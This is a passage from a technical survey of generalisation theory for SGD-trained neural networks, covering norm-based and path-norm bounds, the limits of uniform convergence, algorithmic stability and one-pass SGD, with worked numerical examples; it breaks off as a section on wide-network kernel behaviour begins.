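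Wang and Ma (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*, use the standard link to the gap. If the loss lies in $[0,b]$ and is Lipschitz continuous in the network's output with constant $K$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2K\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)+3b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x_i\|\le1$, a bound on the norm can replace $P$. The $w$ that best matches a given set of signs $\sigma_i$ points along $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, and the value of the match is $B\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|/n$. The cross terms in the squared length of this sum average to zero, so its expected length is at most $\sqrt n$ and the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt n$. With $B=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, this bound is about 0.03, regardless of how many coordinates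 $w$ has.

The bound depends on distance from initialisation because the initial network $f_0$ does not depend on the data. Adding the same $f_0$ to every function in a class adds $\sum_i\sigma_if_0(x_i)$ to the supremum. This term averages to zero over the $\sigma_i$, so only the change during training contributes to the complexity.

For a fully connected ReLU network of $L$ layers, Wang and Ma bound the complexity by

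$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}}{\sqrt n}\prod_{l=1}^LQ_l,$$

where $Q_l$ limits the norm of layer $l$, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The width has disappeared, but the product of norms now stands outside any logarithm. With ten layers of norm 2 and $n=100{,}000$, the bound is about 15. A norm-based bound is therefore useful only if training keeps the norms small, which needs its own proof.

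### Following the norms along the SGD path

Wang and Ma prove this for networks trained on half the squared error, without assuming a smooth loss. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network without biases by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c$. Differentiating at $c=1$ shows that the inner product of a layer's weights $W_l$ with the output's gradient in those weights is the output itself. A full gradient step therefore changes the layer's squared norm by

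$$-\frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(f(x_i)-y_i)f(x_i)+\eta^2\Big\|\frac{\partial\hat R}{\partial W_l}\Big\|^2.$$

Let $e_t=\sqrt{2\hat R(w_t)}$ be the root-mean-square training error and let $C_y\le1$ bound the labels. The first term is then at most $2\eta\,e_t(C_y-e_t)$, which vanishes as the network fits its data. A network that fits quickly therefore has little time to grow. Wang and Ma add these terms over the whole run to get the cumulative loss,

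$$\mathrm{CL}(T)=\sum_{t<T}2\eta_t\,e_t(C_y-e_t).$$

They control the second term by making the steps small and letting them shrink almost like $1/t$. If inputs have length at most 1, outputs are bounded and each layer starts with a norm of about $\kappa$, the gap for full gradient descent is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\big(\kappa^2+\mathrm{CL}(T)\big)^{L/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to a factor that depends on depth and, for convolutional networks, on input size.

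For SGD, the argument bounds only the expected squared norm. A bound that holds with probability 0.99 makes the bracket about 100 times larger, which makes the first term 10,000 times larger for a four-layer network. Wang and Ma's theorem also assumes an unusually small initialisation, in which a layer's squared norm is about $\kappa^2$, a constant. A common initialisation for ReLU layers gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a squared norm of about 2,000.

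Wang and Ma base their claim that the bounds are non-vacuous on plots for two small problems, fitting a function of three variables with a three-layer network and separating the digits 0 and 1 with a four-layer network. For larger VGG image classifiers, they measured only the cumulative loss. This loss depends on the labels, as a useful bound must. On two CIFAR10 classes, it rose from 6.6 with clean labels to 21.2 with 20% label noise and 50.6 with 80%.

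However, it fails as a bound for these larger networks. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so even the clean value enters the bound as $6.6^8$, about 3.6 million. Dividing by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ for the 10,000 training images leaves 36,000. These runs also used a constant step size, which the theorem does not cover.

### Path norms

Another weakness of the ordinary weight norm is that it can change even when a ReLU network's function stays the same. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can greatly increase the norm. The path norm avoids this because it multiplies the weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products.

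Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine this idea with distance from initialisation. For a two-layer network with one output, hidden weights $w_j$, initial values $w_j^{(0)}$ and output weights $v_j$, their measure is

$$\kappa_{\rm path}=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\|.$$

If all output weights are $1/\sqrt m$ and only one neuron moves, by a distance of 1, then $\kappa_{\rm path}=1/\sqrt m$. Earlier bounds used the product of the norm of $v$ and the distance moved by the whole hidden layer, which is 1 in this case.

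Their theorem allows any Lipschitz activation and any bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the output. For inputs of length 1 the gap is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{\kappa_{\rm path}+A\|v\|}{\sqrt n}+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $A$ is the root-mean-square length of the hidden layer's output at initialisation. The term $A\|v\|$ is there because the output weights also train, so they can recombine the initial hidden neurons to fit the labels. For ReLU networks, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of all networks within a given distance of the start. It matches their upper bound up to a logarithm, so a substantially better result would need a smaller class or a different method.

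Lei and Xie evaluated the bound, including all its constants, on two-class problems: the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR10 (10,000 images). The bound stayed below 1 at every width tested, up to $2^{18}$ neurons on MNIST and $2^{17}$ on CIFAR10. None of the earlier bounds they tested stayed below 1 at every width. For the largest network, which has over 200 million weights, the parameter-counting rate $\sqrt{dm/n}$ is about 144 before constants.

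This is real progress, but a bound below 1 can still be weak, since guessing between two classes already gives an error rate of 0.5. Training also stopped early, which limits how far the weights move. It ended once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR10.

For deeper networks, Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, adds a penalty on a version of the path norm to the training loss. The theorem allows any width and depth and does not assume a bounded loss, but the target must lie in a class of functions that wide networks with bounded path norm can approximate. Apart from the approximation error, the squared prediction error is at most of order $P\log n/n$ in narrow networks. In wide networks it falls roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, with a factor that depends on depth and input dimension. These guarantees hold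 for the minimiser of the penalised loss, so applying them to plain SGD would also require proving that SGD finds such a network.

### A case where two-sided bounds fail

Norm-based bounds shrink with more data only if the norms grow slowly enough. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports a test of this on MNIST with five-layer networks of width 1,024. The networks were trained by SGD with batches of one example until they classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of 10. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from initialisation grew at least like $n^{0.4}$ and the two norm-based bounds they computed grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, using ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least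 4.8.

Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not help, because networks trained from the same initialisation on two separate samples also ended up farther apart as $n$ grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem in which the fault lies with uniform convergence itself. Each input has a short signal part $x_1=2yu$, with $y=\pm1$ and $\|u\|=1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $x_2$ of $D$ independent normal coordinates with variance $32/D$. One pass of gradient steps from zero, raising $y\,\langle w,x\rangle$ on each example, gives the weights

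$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_{2,i}.$$

The signal contributes $4n\|u\|^2=4$ to $y\langle w,x\rangle$ on every example. On a training example, the noise adds about $\|x_{2,i}\|^2\approx32$, for a total of 36. On a fresh example, the noise contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 if $D=1{,}024n$. The classifier then misclassifies about three in 100,000 fresh examples.

If we reverse the noise part of every training example and keep the labels, the total becomes $4-32=-28$, so the classifier misclassifies every reversed example. Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for all networks. If $\delta\le1/4$, it cannot exclude one member of nearly every such pair. It must therefore hold for some network with population loss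 at most $\varepsilon$ and empirical loss 1 on the reversed sample, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

This holds even if the class contains only networks that the algorithm returns on typical samples, all with small population loss. Bounds based on norms are no better, because the weights here have norm about $6\sqrt n$. With a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises to 36, the complexity term $2K\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is then about 1.9 at every $n$.

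A similar failure appears in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them, while its error on fresh data fell roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of training points. The evidence here is experimental, since no formula for the trained weights is available.

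The result rules out two-sided bounds, on $|R-\hat R|$, for these algorithms and distributions. It also covers bounds that give each network its own value, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds. It does not rule out purely one-sided bounds on $R-\hat R$, because the networks that cause the problem have a training loss $\hat R$ above $R$. It also does not cover training with weight decay or another explicit penalty.

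This is consistent with the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. Chatterjee and Zielinski explain that the theorem concerns a whole learning problem, so uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution. Lei and Xie's values below 1 are also consistent with this, because their data are different and they varied the width at a fixed sample size, so their experiments do not show how their bound changes with $n$.

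### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a predictor $Q$ that behaves like the trained network $\hat w$ but depends less on the sample. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(\hat w)-\hat R(\hat w)]=\mathbb E[R(\hat w)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(\hat w)].$$

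Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. In the linear problem above, a natural surrogate sets $w_2=0$. This surrogate has very few weights, and a direct calculation shows that removing $w_2$ rarely changes the answer on fresh data. The covering argument also compares each network with a nearby one, but it requires the difference to be small for every network in the class.

One of their examples has inputs of $2d$ bits and a classifier that errs only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. Two-sided bounds for this classifier are close to 1. The surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with random bits and averages over the replacements. With 100 bits, 100,000 samples and $k=30$, their bound on the gap is about 0.001. The example shows that discarding a little of the data can be enough to get a small bound, but its classifier uses the true labelling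 rule, so it is not a model of SGD.

They also analyse linear regression with noisy labels, where the surrogate is the smallest-norm solution that fits the same inputs with noiseless labels. After correcting an error, they recover the known result that the fitted solution approaches the best possible loss, under the same conditions as Bartlett and colleagues. In general, the method depends on finding a good surrogate, which the decomposition does not supply.

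### Bounding only the predictors that fit the data

In the reversed-noise example, the problematic classifier fits the original sample but fails on the reversed one. A bound for the reversed sample therefore excludes this classifier if it covers only predictors with zero training loss on that sample. Textbooks have long used this restriction for noiseless labels. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, show that it can also work with noise.

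The labels are a linear function of a few signal coordinates plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each input also has a huge number of small "junk" coordinates, which let a linear predictor fit the noise exactly. The smallest-norm predictor with zero training loss approaches the best possible population loss, $\sigma^2$, so its gap is about $\sigma^2$.

A two-sided bound cannot establish this. Reversing the junk coordinates reverses the fitted noise, so the training errors become twice the noise and the empirical loss rises to $4\sigma^2$. Any two-sided bound must therefore be at least $3\sigma^2$, and one that covers all predictors of equal or smaller norm grows without limit. But among predictors with zero training loss and norm at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible, the largest gap tends to $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A norm 10% above the minimum raises the population loss by at most 21%,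 which is useful because training seldom finds the exact minimum.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to linear regression with normal inputs of any covariance. With high probability, every predictor $w$ with zero training loss and norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$R(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $B$ is at least the norm of the true weights $w^\star$ and $\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. If the inputs spread their variance over many more than $n$ directions, the smallest-norm solution has a norm of about $\|w^\star\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$, and the bound becomes

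$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^\star\|\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n}\Big)^2.$$

For $\sigma^2=0.1$, $\|w^\star\|=1$, $\mathbb E\|x\|^2=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, the bound is 0.106, close to the unavoidable 0.1. The correction factors matter here, since an older, more general bound of the same form has a constant of up to $200{,}000\log^3n$, which is too large to be useful here. Koehler and colleagues obtain a leading constant of 1, but their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear model.

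## Bounding the gap by following the algorithm: stability and fresh samples

Capacity bounds must hold for every network in a set. We can instead follow the training algorithm and ask how much its result depends on any single example. The algorithm is stable if replacing one example in, say, 10,000 hardly changes the trained network. The network's loss on that example then cannot be much lower than its loss on a fresh one. If SGD uses each example only once, we can bound the population loss directly, without bounding the gap.

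### Average stability equals the expected gap

Let $w_S$ be the weights that training returns on the sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$. Draw $n$ further examples $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. The average stability is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_S;z_i')-\ell(w_{S^{(i)}};z_i')\big].$$

Each term compares two networks on the same example $z_i'$, which only the second network had in its training set.

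The weights $w_S$ do not depend on $z_i'$, so the first loss has expected value $\mathbb E[R(w_S)]$. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them does not change any expected value, so the second loss has expected value $\mathbb E[\ell(w_{S^{(i)}};z_i')]=\mathbb E[\ell(w_S;z_i)]$. Averaging this over $i$ gives $\mathbb E[\hat R(w_S)]$. The average stability therefore equals the expected generalisation gap for any algorithm and any loss with finite expected values.

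The lookup table from the opening section illustrates the identity. With binary labels, a table that has not stored $z_i'$ guesses its label and has an expected loss of 0.5 on it, while a table that has stored it has a loss of 0. The average stability and the gap are therefore both 0.5.

This average depends on the unknown distribution. Proofs therefore often bound a worst case, the uniform stability $\varepsilon_{\rm stab}$. It is the smallest number such that

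$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(w_S;z)-\ell(w_{S'};z)\big]\le\varepsilon_{\rm stab}$$

for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation covers only the algorithm's own randomness. No term of the average can exceed $\varepsilon_{\rm stab}$, so the expected gap cannot either.

### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bound the uniform stability of SGD by comparing two runs on training sets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and draw the same sequence of indices. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ steps. If the loss is Lipschitz continuous with constant $G$, the final networks' losses on any example differ by at most $G\delta_T$, so a bound on the expected value of $\delta_T$ gives a bound on the stability.

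With probability $1/n$, a step draws the position where the training sets differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta G$, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$. Otherwise, both runs take a gradient step on the same example. If $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives on the line between $w_t$ and $w_t'$, the two gradients differ by $H(w_t-w_t')$, so

$$w_{t+1}-w_{t+1}'=(I-\eta H)(w_t-w_t').$$

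The step multiplies the separation along a direction of curvature $c$ by $1-\eta c$. If the loss is convex and smooth, $c$ lies between 0 and $\beta$, so the separation cannot grow when $\eta\le2/\beta$. If the loss is not convex, $c$ can be as low as $-\beta$, and the separation can grow by a factor of $1+\eta\beta$.

In the convex case, the expected distance therefore increases by at most $2\eta G/n$ per step. Adding up $T$ steps with step sizes $\eta_t$ gives

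$$\varepsilon_{\rm stab}\le\frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

With $G=\beta=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and steps of 0.01, one pass over the data gives a bound of 0.02. A hundred passes give a bound of 2, which is vacuous for losses in $[0,1]$. If every curvature is at least some $\gamma>0$, for example because of weight decay, each shared step shrinks the distance. SGD with projection onto a ball then has a bound of $2G^2/(\gamma n)$ for constant steps of at most $1/\beta$. With $\gamma=0.01$ and the same $G$ and $n$, this is 0.02 for any number of passes.

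For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the two runs are identical until they draw the differing example. The probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and in that case a loss in $[0,1]$ can differ by at most 1. After step $t_0$, step sizes of at most $c/t$ keep the growth under control, and

$$\varepsilon_{\rm stab}\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2G^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

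With $c=1$, the best choice is $t_0=\sqrt{2T}$, which is 141 steps for one pass and 1,414 for a hundred.

| Loss and step size | One pass | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, $\eta=0.01$ | 0.02 | 2 |
| Non-convex, $\eta_t=1/t$ | 0.028 | 0.28 |

The non-convex bound grows more slowly only because its steps become tiny. Steps of $1/t$ add up to 9.8 over the first pass and 14.4 over a hundred passes, while steps of 0.01 add up to 100 and 10,000 respectively. Richards and Kuzborskij note that such short steps can leave the training loss almost unchanged. For very wide two-layer networks, they cite a bound on the training loss that shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta d/n$ at each step of full gradient descent. With $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and steps of $1/t$, this bound falls by only 13% in a million steps.

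The argument fails when the step size is constant. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, the distance can grow by 1% per step, and the bound on the expected distance exceeds 1 after about 860 steps. Waiting for the differing example helps only while SGD is unlikely to have drawn it, so the best bound is roughly $T/n$, which is 0.97 after one pass. Some losses do separate the runs this fast. For example, two nearby starting points on opposite sides of the top of the bump in the W-shaped loss move towards different minima.

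Uniform stability also covers every training set, including those with random labels, so it is at least 0.90 for the small Inception network from the random-label experiment when measured by error rate. Bounds that use the training loss can avoid this limit.

### Constant steps in wide networks

Only negative curvature pushes the runs apart, and a wide two-layer network with smooth activations has very little of it. For the tanh network from the section on smoothness, with 10,000 neurons and $\eta=0.28$, smoothness alone allows the distance between the runs to double about every 3 steps. Where errors are at most 2, however, the lowest curvature is about $-0.015$, so doubling takes at least 160 steps.

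Richards and Kuzborskij use this for full gradient descent on squared loss. The differing example now enters every step, with weight $1/n$. They show that the shared examples multiply the squared distance by at most about $1+\eta\sqrt{\eta t/m}$ at step $t$. The product of these factors over $T$ steps stays bounded if $\eta\sqrt{\eta T/m}\le1/T$, which holds when the width $m$ is at least $(\eta T)^3$, up to constants.

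They also replace the constant $G$ with the training loss. Let $D^2$ be the expected squared distance between $w_S$ and $w_{S^{(i)}}$, averaged over $i$. Smoothness and the self-bounding property, $\|\nabla\ell\|^2\le2\beta\ell$, give

$$\mathbb E[R(w_S)-\hat R(w_S)]\le\sqrt{2\beta\,\mathbb E[\hat R(w_S)]\,D^2}+\frac\beta2D^2.$$

With $\beta=1$, a training loss of 0.01 and $D=0.05$, this is 0.008. The self-bounding property also limits how far the differing example can push the runs apart. The gap after $T$ steps is then at most of order

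$$\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}+\frac{\eta^2T}{n^2}\Big)\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E[\hat R(w_t)],$$

so a network that fits its data quickly has a smaller bound than one that needs a long time. Random labels usually make this sum larger.

To bound the population loss, they also need the training loss to fall. Their bound on it has an error term of order $(\eta T)^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, and reducing this to $1/(\eta T)$ raises the required width to $(\eta T)^5$. The population loss is then at most

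$$\Big(1+C\,\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\eta T}{n}\Big)\Big)\,\mathbb E\Big[\min_w\Big\{\hat R(w)+O\Big(\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{\eta T}\Big)\Big\}\Big].$$

The minimum is small if some network close to the initial weights fits the data. With label noise, the population loss approaches the noise level if $\eta T$ grows more slowly than $n$, so training has to stop early. At $\eta T=n$, the first factor stays above 1, so the bound does not reach the noise level.

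*Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* reduces the required width to $(\eta T)^3$ and extends the result to SGD. Richards and Kuzborskij had bounded the distance between the two runs by how far each moves from the start, which is of order $\sqrt{\eta t}$. The later paper uses the fact that the runs share all but one training example, which gives a distance of order $(\eta t)^{3/2}/n$ for gradient descent. For $\eta t=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the two expressions are 10 and 0.1.

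SGD with a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ reaches an average excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ after about $n$ steps, if the best network lies at a fixed distance from the starting point. Full gradient descent reaches the same rate in about $\sqrt n$ steps but uses all $n$ examples in each. For $n=10{,}000$ and constants set to 1, full gradient descent computes a million single-example gradients, while SGD computes 10,000.

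For the tanh network with initial losses of at most 0.5, $\eta=0.01$ and $T=n=10{,}000$, the stability theorem for SGD requires about 81 million neurons, which is thousands for every training example. If the training loss averages 0.1 during training and is also 0.1 at the end, the theorem gives a useful bound of 0.029 on the expected gap.

### Logarithmic width for separable classes

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, greatly reduce the required growth in width for classification. Their analysis covers full gradient descent on losses such as the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the label $\pm1$ times the network's output. The slope of this loss is never larger in size than the loss itself. The chain rule then gives a curvature limit that tightens as training succeeds:

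$$\lambda_{\min}(\nabla^2\hat R(w))\ge-\frac{c}{\sqrt m}\,\hat R(w),$$

where $c$ depends on the activation and the size of the inputs. The total growth in the distance between two runs is therefore roughly at most the exponential of $\tfrac{c}{\sqrt m}\,\eta\sum_t\hat R(w_t)$. If some network within a distance of order $\log T$ from the start has a training loss of $1/T$, this sum, multiplied by $\eta$, is of order $\log^2T$. A width of order $\log^4T$ is then enough to keep the growth bounded.

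This condition holds, for example, if a hyperplane separates the classes with margin $\gamma$, meaning that every input is at least $\gamma$ from the hyperplane. After about $n$ steps, the expected population loss is of order $1/(\gamma^2n)$, up to logarithms. The required width can still be large, even though it grows only logarithmically. For tanh neurons, inputs of length at most 1, $\gamma=0.5$ and a million samples and steps, the gap bound is 0.07, but the width condition requires about 23 billion neurons.

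ReLU networks need another method because ReLU has a kink, so there is no matrix of second derivatives to bound. In *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) still follow the path of gradient descent, but they use Rademacher complexity instead of stability. They prove that the weights stay close to a good reference network and that each neuron moves by at most order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. On any one input, only a few neurons can switch between active and inactive, and a crude bound is enough for those. The others respond linearly to changes in their weights, so the much smaller complexity of linear functions applies to them.

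This gives the rate $1/(\gamma^2n)$ with high probability, where earlier work on ReLU networks had $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. Here $\gamma$ is the margin with which the network's gradients at initialisation separate the classes. The required width grows like $\log^8n$ and like $\gamma^{-8}$. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends on only two of the $d$ coordinates, and the proof guarantees a margin of $1/(120d)$. With that margin and $d=10$, $\gamma^{-8}$ alone exceeds $10^{24}$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) obtains optimal rates for deep ReLU networks on data separable in the same sense, with only polynomial dependence on depth.

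The table compares the results, without constants. Rows for squared loss assume that the best network lies at a fixed distance from the start.

| Result | Setting | Width | $\eta T$ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Squared loss, noisy labels | $n^{5/2}$ | $\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| | Squared loss, perfect fit possible | $n^5$ | $n$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| *Stability and Generalization Analysis* | Squared loss, noisy labels | $n^{3/2}$ | $\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
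| | Squared loss, perfect fit possible | $n^3$ | $n$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Separable classes, smooth activation | $\log^4n$ | $n$ | $n^{-1}$, up to logarithms |
| Lei and colleagues | Separable classes, ReLU | $\log^8n$ | $n$ | $n^{-1}$, up to logarithms |

### Kinks, momentum and rounding

The convex argument depends on smoothness. If a convex loss has a kink, two runs on opposite sides of it can move apart even when they draw the same example. Convexity still ensures that the squared distance between the runs grows by at most $4\eta^2G^2$ per step, so the distance is at most $2\eta G\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The chance that the runs have separated is at most $T/n$, and multiplying the two bounds gives an expected distance of at most order $\eta T^{3/2}/n$. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD*, list this rate as the best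 possible for SGD, crediting Bassily and colleagues. After one pass over 10,000 examples with a step size of 0.01, the rate equals 1, compared with 0.02 for a smooth loss.

Momentum carries past gradients into later steps. Hardt and colleagues suggested that it might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. Attia and Koren later proved that the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method can deteriorate exponentially with the number of steps, even for convex losses. A 2021 analysis gave a positive result for strongly convex losses and proposed using momentum only early in training. Lei and colleagues' 2026 paper on momentum shows that SGD with a fixed momentum parameter $\mu$ is stable on smooth convex losses, where stability is measured by the average distance between runs. Momentum worsens their bound by a factor of at most order $(1-\mu)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 for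 $\mu=0.9$ and 1,000 for $\mu=0.99$. Part of this factor arises because adding up past gradients multiplies the long-run step size by $1/(1-\mu)$. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is still of order $1/\sqrt n$.

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, although computers store weights with finite precision. Shin and Park study convex, smooth losses when each update is rounded to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta=0.01$ and one example changes the full gradient step from 0.004999 to 0.005001. The first step rounds to 0 and the second to 0.01, so after 10,000 such steps the weights are 100 apart, compared with 0.02 without rounding.

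The uniform stability of rounded gradient descent can therefore grow in proportion to $T$ however large $n$ is, which makes the stability bound vacuous. The actual gap is smaller, because few training sets lie so close to a rounding threshold, but it can still be of order $T/\sqrt n$, compared with $T/n$ for exact arithmetic. Rounded SGD has uniform stability of order $T/n$ with a single weight, but this can rise to $T^2/n$ with two or more. These are worst cases, and the lower bounds for gradient descent shrink with $\Delta$ until they reach the exact-arithmetic rate.

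### From an average to a single training set

Most of the stability results above bound only the expected gap. For a single training set, a 2002 argument by Bousquet and Elisseeff multiplies the stability term by $\sqrt n$. With $\varepsilon_{\rm stab}=0.02$, $n=10{,}000$ and a failure probability of 0.01, this term is 4.3 before constants. By 2020, Bousquet and colleagues had replaced $\sqrt n$ with $\log n$, which brings the term down to 0.85. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, remove the logarithm too. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

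$$|R(w_S)-\hat R(w_S)|\le C\Big(\varepsilon_{\rm stab}\log(1/\delta)+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big)$$

for a deterministic algorithm with losses in $[0,b]$ and a universal constant $C$. With $b=1$, the expression in brackets is 0.11. A matching lower bound shows that uniform stability alone cannot give a better rate.

Unlike full gradient descent from a fixed start, SGD is randomised. For randomised algorithms, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume that the loss changes little in mean square over the algorithm's random choices. They bound the root-mean-square gap over those choices, with high probability over the training set, so a particular run of SGD may still have a larger gap.

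### Fresh data at every step

If SGD uses each example only once, the weights $w_t$ depend only on earlier examples. The gradient on the next example $z_t$ is then an unbiased estimate of $\nabla R(w_t)$, so SGD works directly on the population loss. For a convex loss, expand the squared distance to the best weights:

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^\star\|^2=\|w_t-w^\star\|^2-2\eta\langle\nabla\ell(w_t;z_t),w_t-w^\star\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla\ell(w_t;z_t)\|^2.$$

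By convexity, the inner product is on average at least $R(w_t)-R(w^\star)$. Summing over $n$ steps from an initial distance $D$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbb E[R(w_t)]-R(w^\star)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

With $\eta=D/(G\sqrt n)$, the right-hand side is $DG/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 for $D=G=1$ and $n=10{,}000$. By convexity, the average of the weight vectors does at least as well. The proof doesn't require smoothness or a bound on the gap.

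A related argument, online-to-batch conversion, also works for non-convex networks. Record the loss on each example just before SGD trains on it. Given the earlier examples, its expected value is $R(w_t)$. The recorded losses are not independent, but Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to this kind of sequence. For losses in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nR(w_t)\le\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(w_t;z_t)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

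Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of 10,000 examples, each tested before SGD trains on it. With $\delta=0.01$, the networks along the training path then have an average population error of at most 9.5%, whatever their width or depth. This bound applies to a network from a randomly chosen step and may not hold for the last one. It can also be computed only after training, so a guarantee in advance still requires a proof that SGD lowers the population loss.

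One-pass SGD can even succeed when its training loss is high. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) construct a non-smooth convex problem in which the excess risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$ but the training loss stays a constant amount above the population loss. Each example is a long string of bits, mostly zeros, and the loss penalises weights at the positions of its ones. There are so many positions that, at each step, some position holds a one in every earlier example. Another term in the loss makes SGD change the weight at that position, which raises the loss on the earlier examples. Later examples almost certainly have a zero there, so the change doesn't raise their loss and their gradients don't undo it.

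With steps of $1/\sqrt n$ and $n=10{,}000$, an example from the middle of the run has ones at about 5,000 positions that SGD later changes by 0.01 each, so its penalty is $0.01\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx0.7$. The gap, population minus empirical loss, is therefore large and negative. Average stability equals the expected gap, so SGD cannot be stable here, even in that weakest sense. In a variant with nonconvex individual losses, the gap can also be large and positive while the population loss is close to its minimum.

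The construction does not conflict with the bound of Hardt and colleagues, because that bound requires smooth losses. For $n=10{,}000$, the construction needs so many dimensions that the number has more than 100,000 digits, so it shows a limit on proof methods and is not evidence that ordinary networks behave this way. The effect also depends on using each example exactly once. Koren and colleagues show that if SGD draws examples at random with replacement, a suitable average of its weights has an excess risk and a gap that are both of order at most $1/\sqrt n$.

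Using fresh data requires a new example for every step. In the convex case this is a minor limitation. If SGD instead makes many passes with very small steps, combining the stability bound for averaged weights with the bound on the training loss gives an excess risk of $\sqrt2\,DG/\sqrt n$, slightly worse than the one-pass guarantee. For non-convex losses, the number of examples needed can be impractically large. With $\beta=\sigma=\Delta=1$, where $\Delta$ is again the initial excess loss, the general step count was 80,000 for a gradient of 0.1, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10. A gradient of 0.01 would take 800 million fresh examples.

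## Very wide networks: training that tracks a kernel method

The general step counts are so large because they cover every smooth loss, including many that no network produces. For a very wide network, a proof can use something more specific. Near the random initial weights $w_0$, the output is almost linear in the weights:

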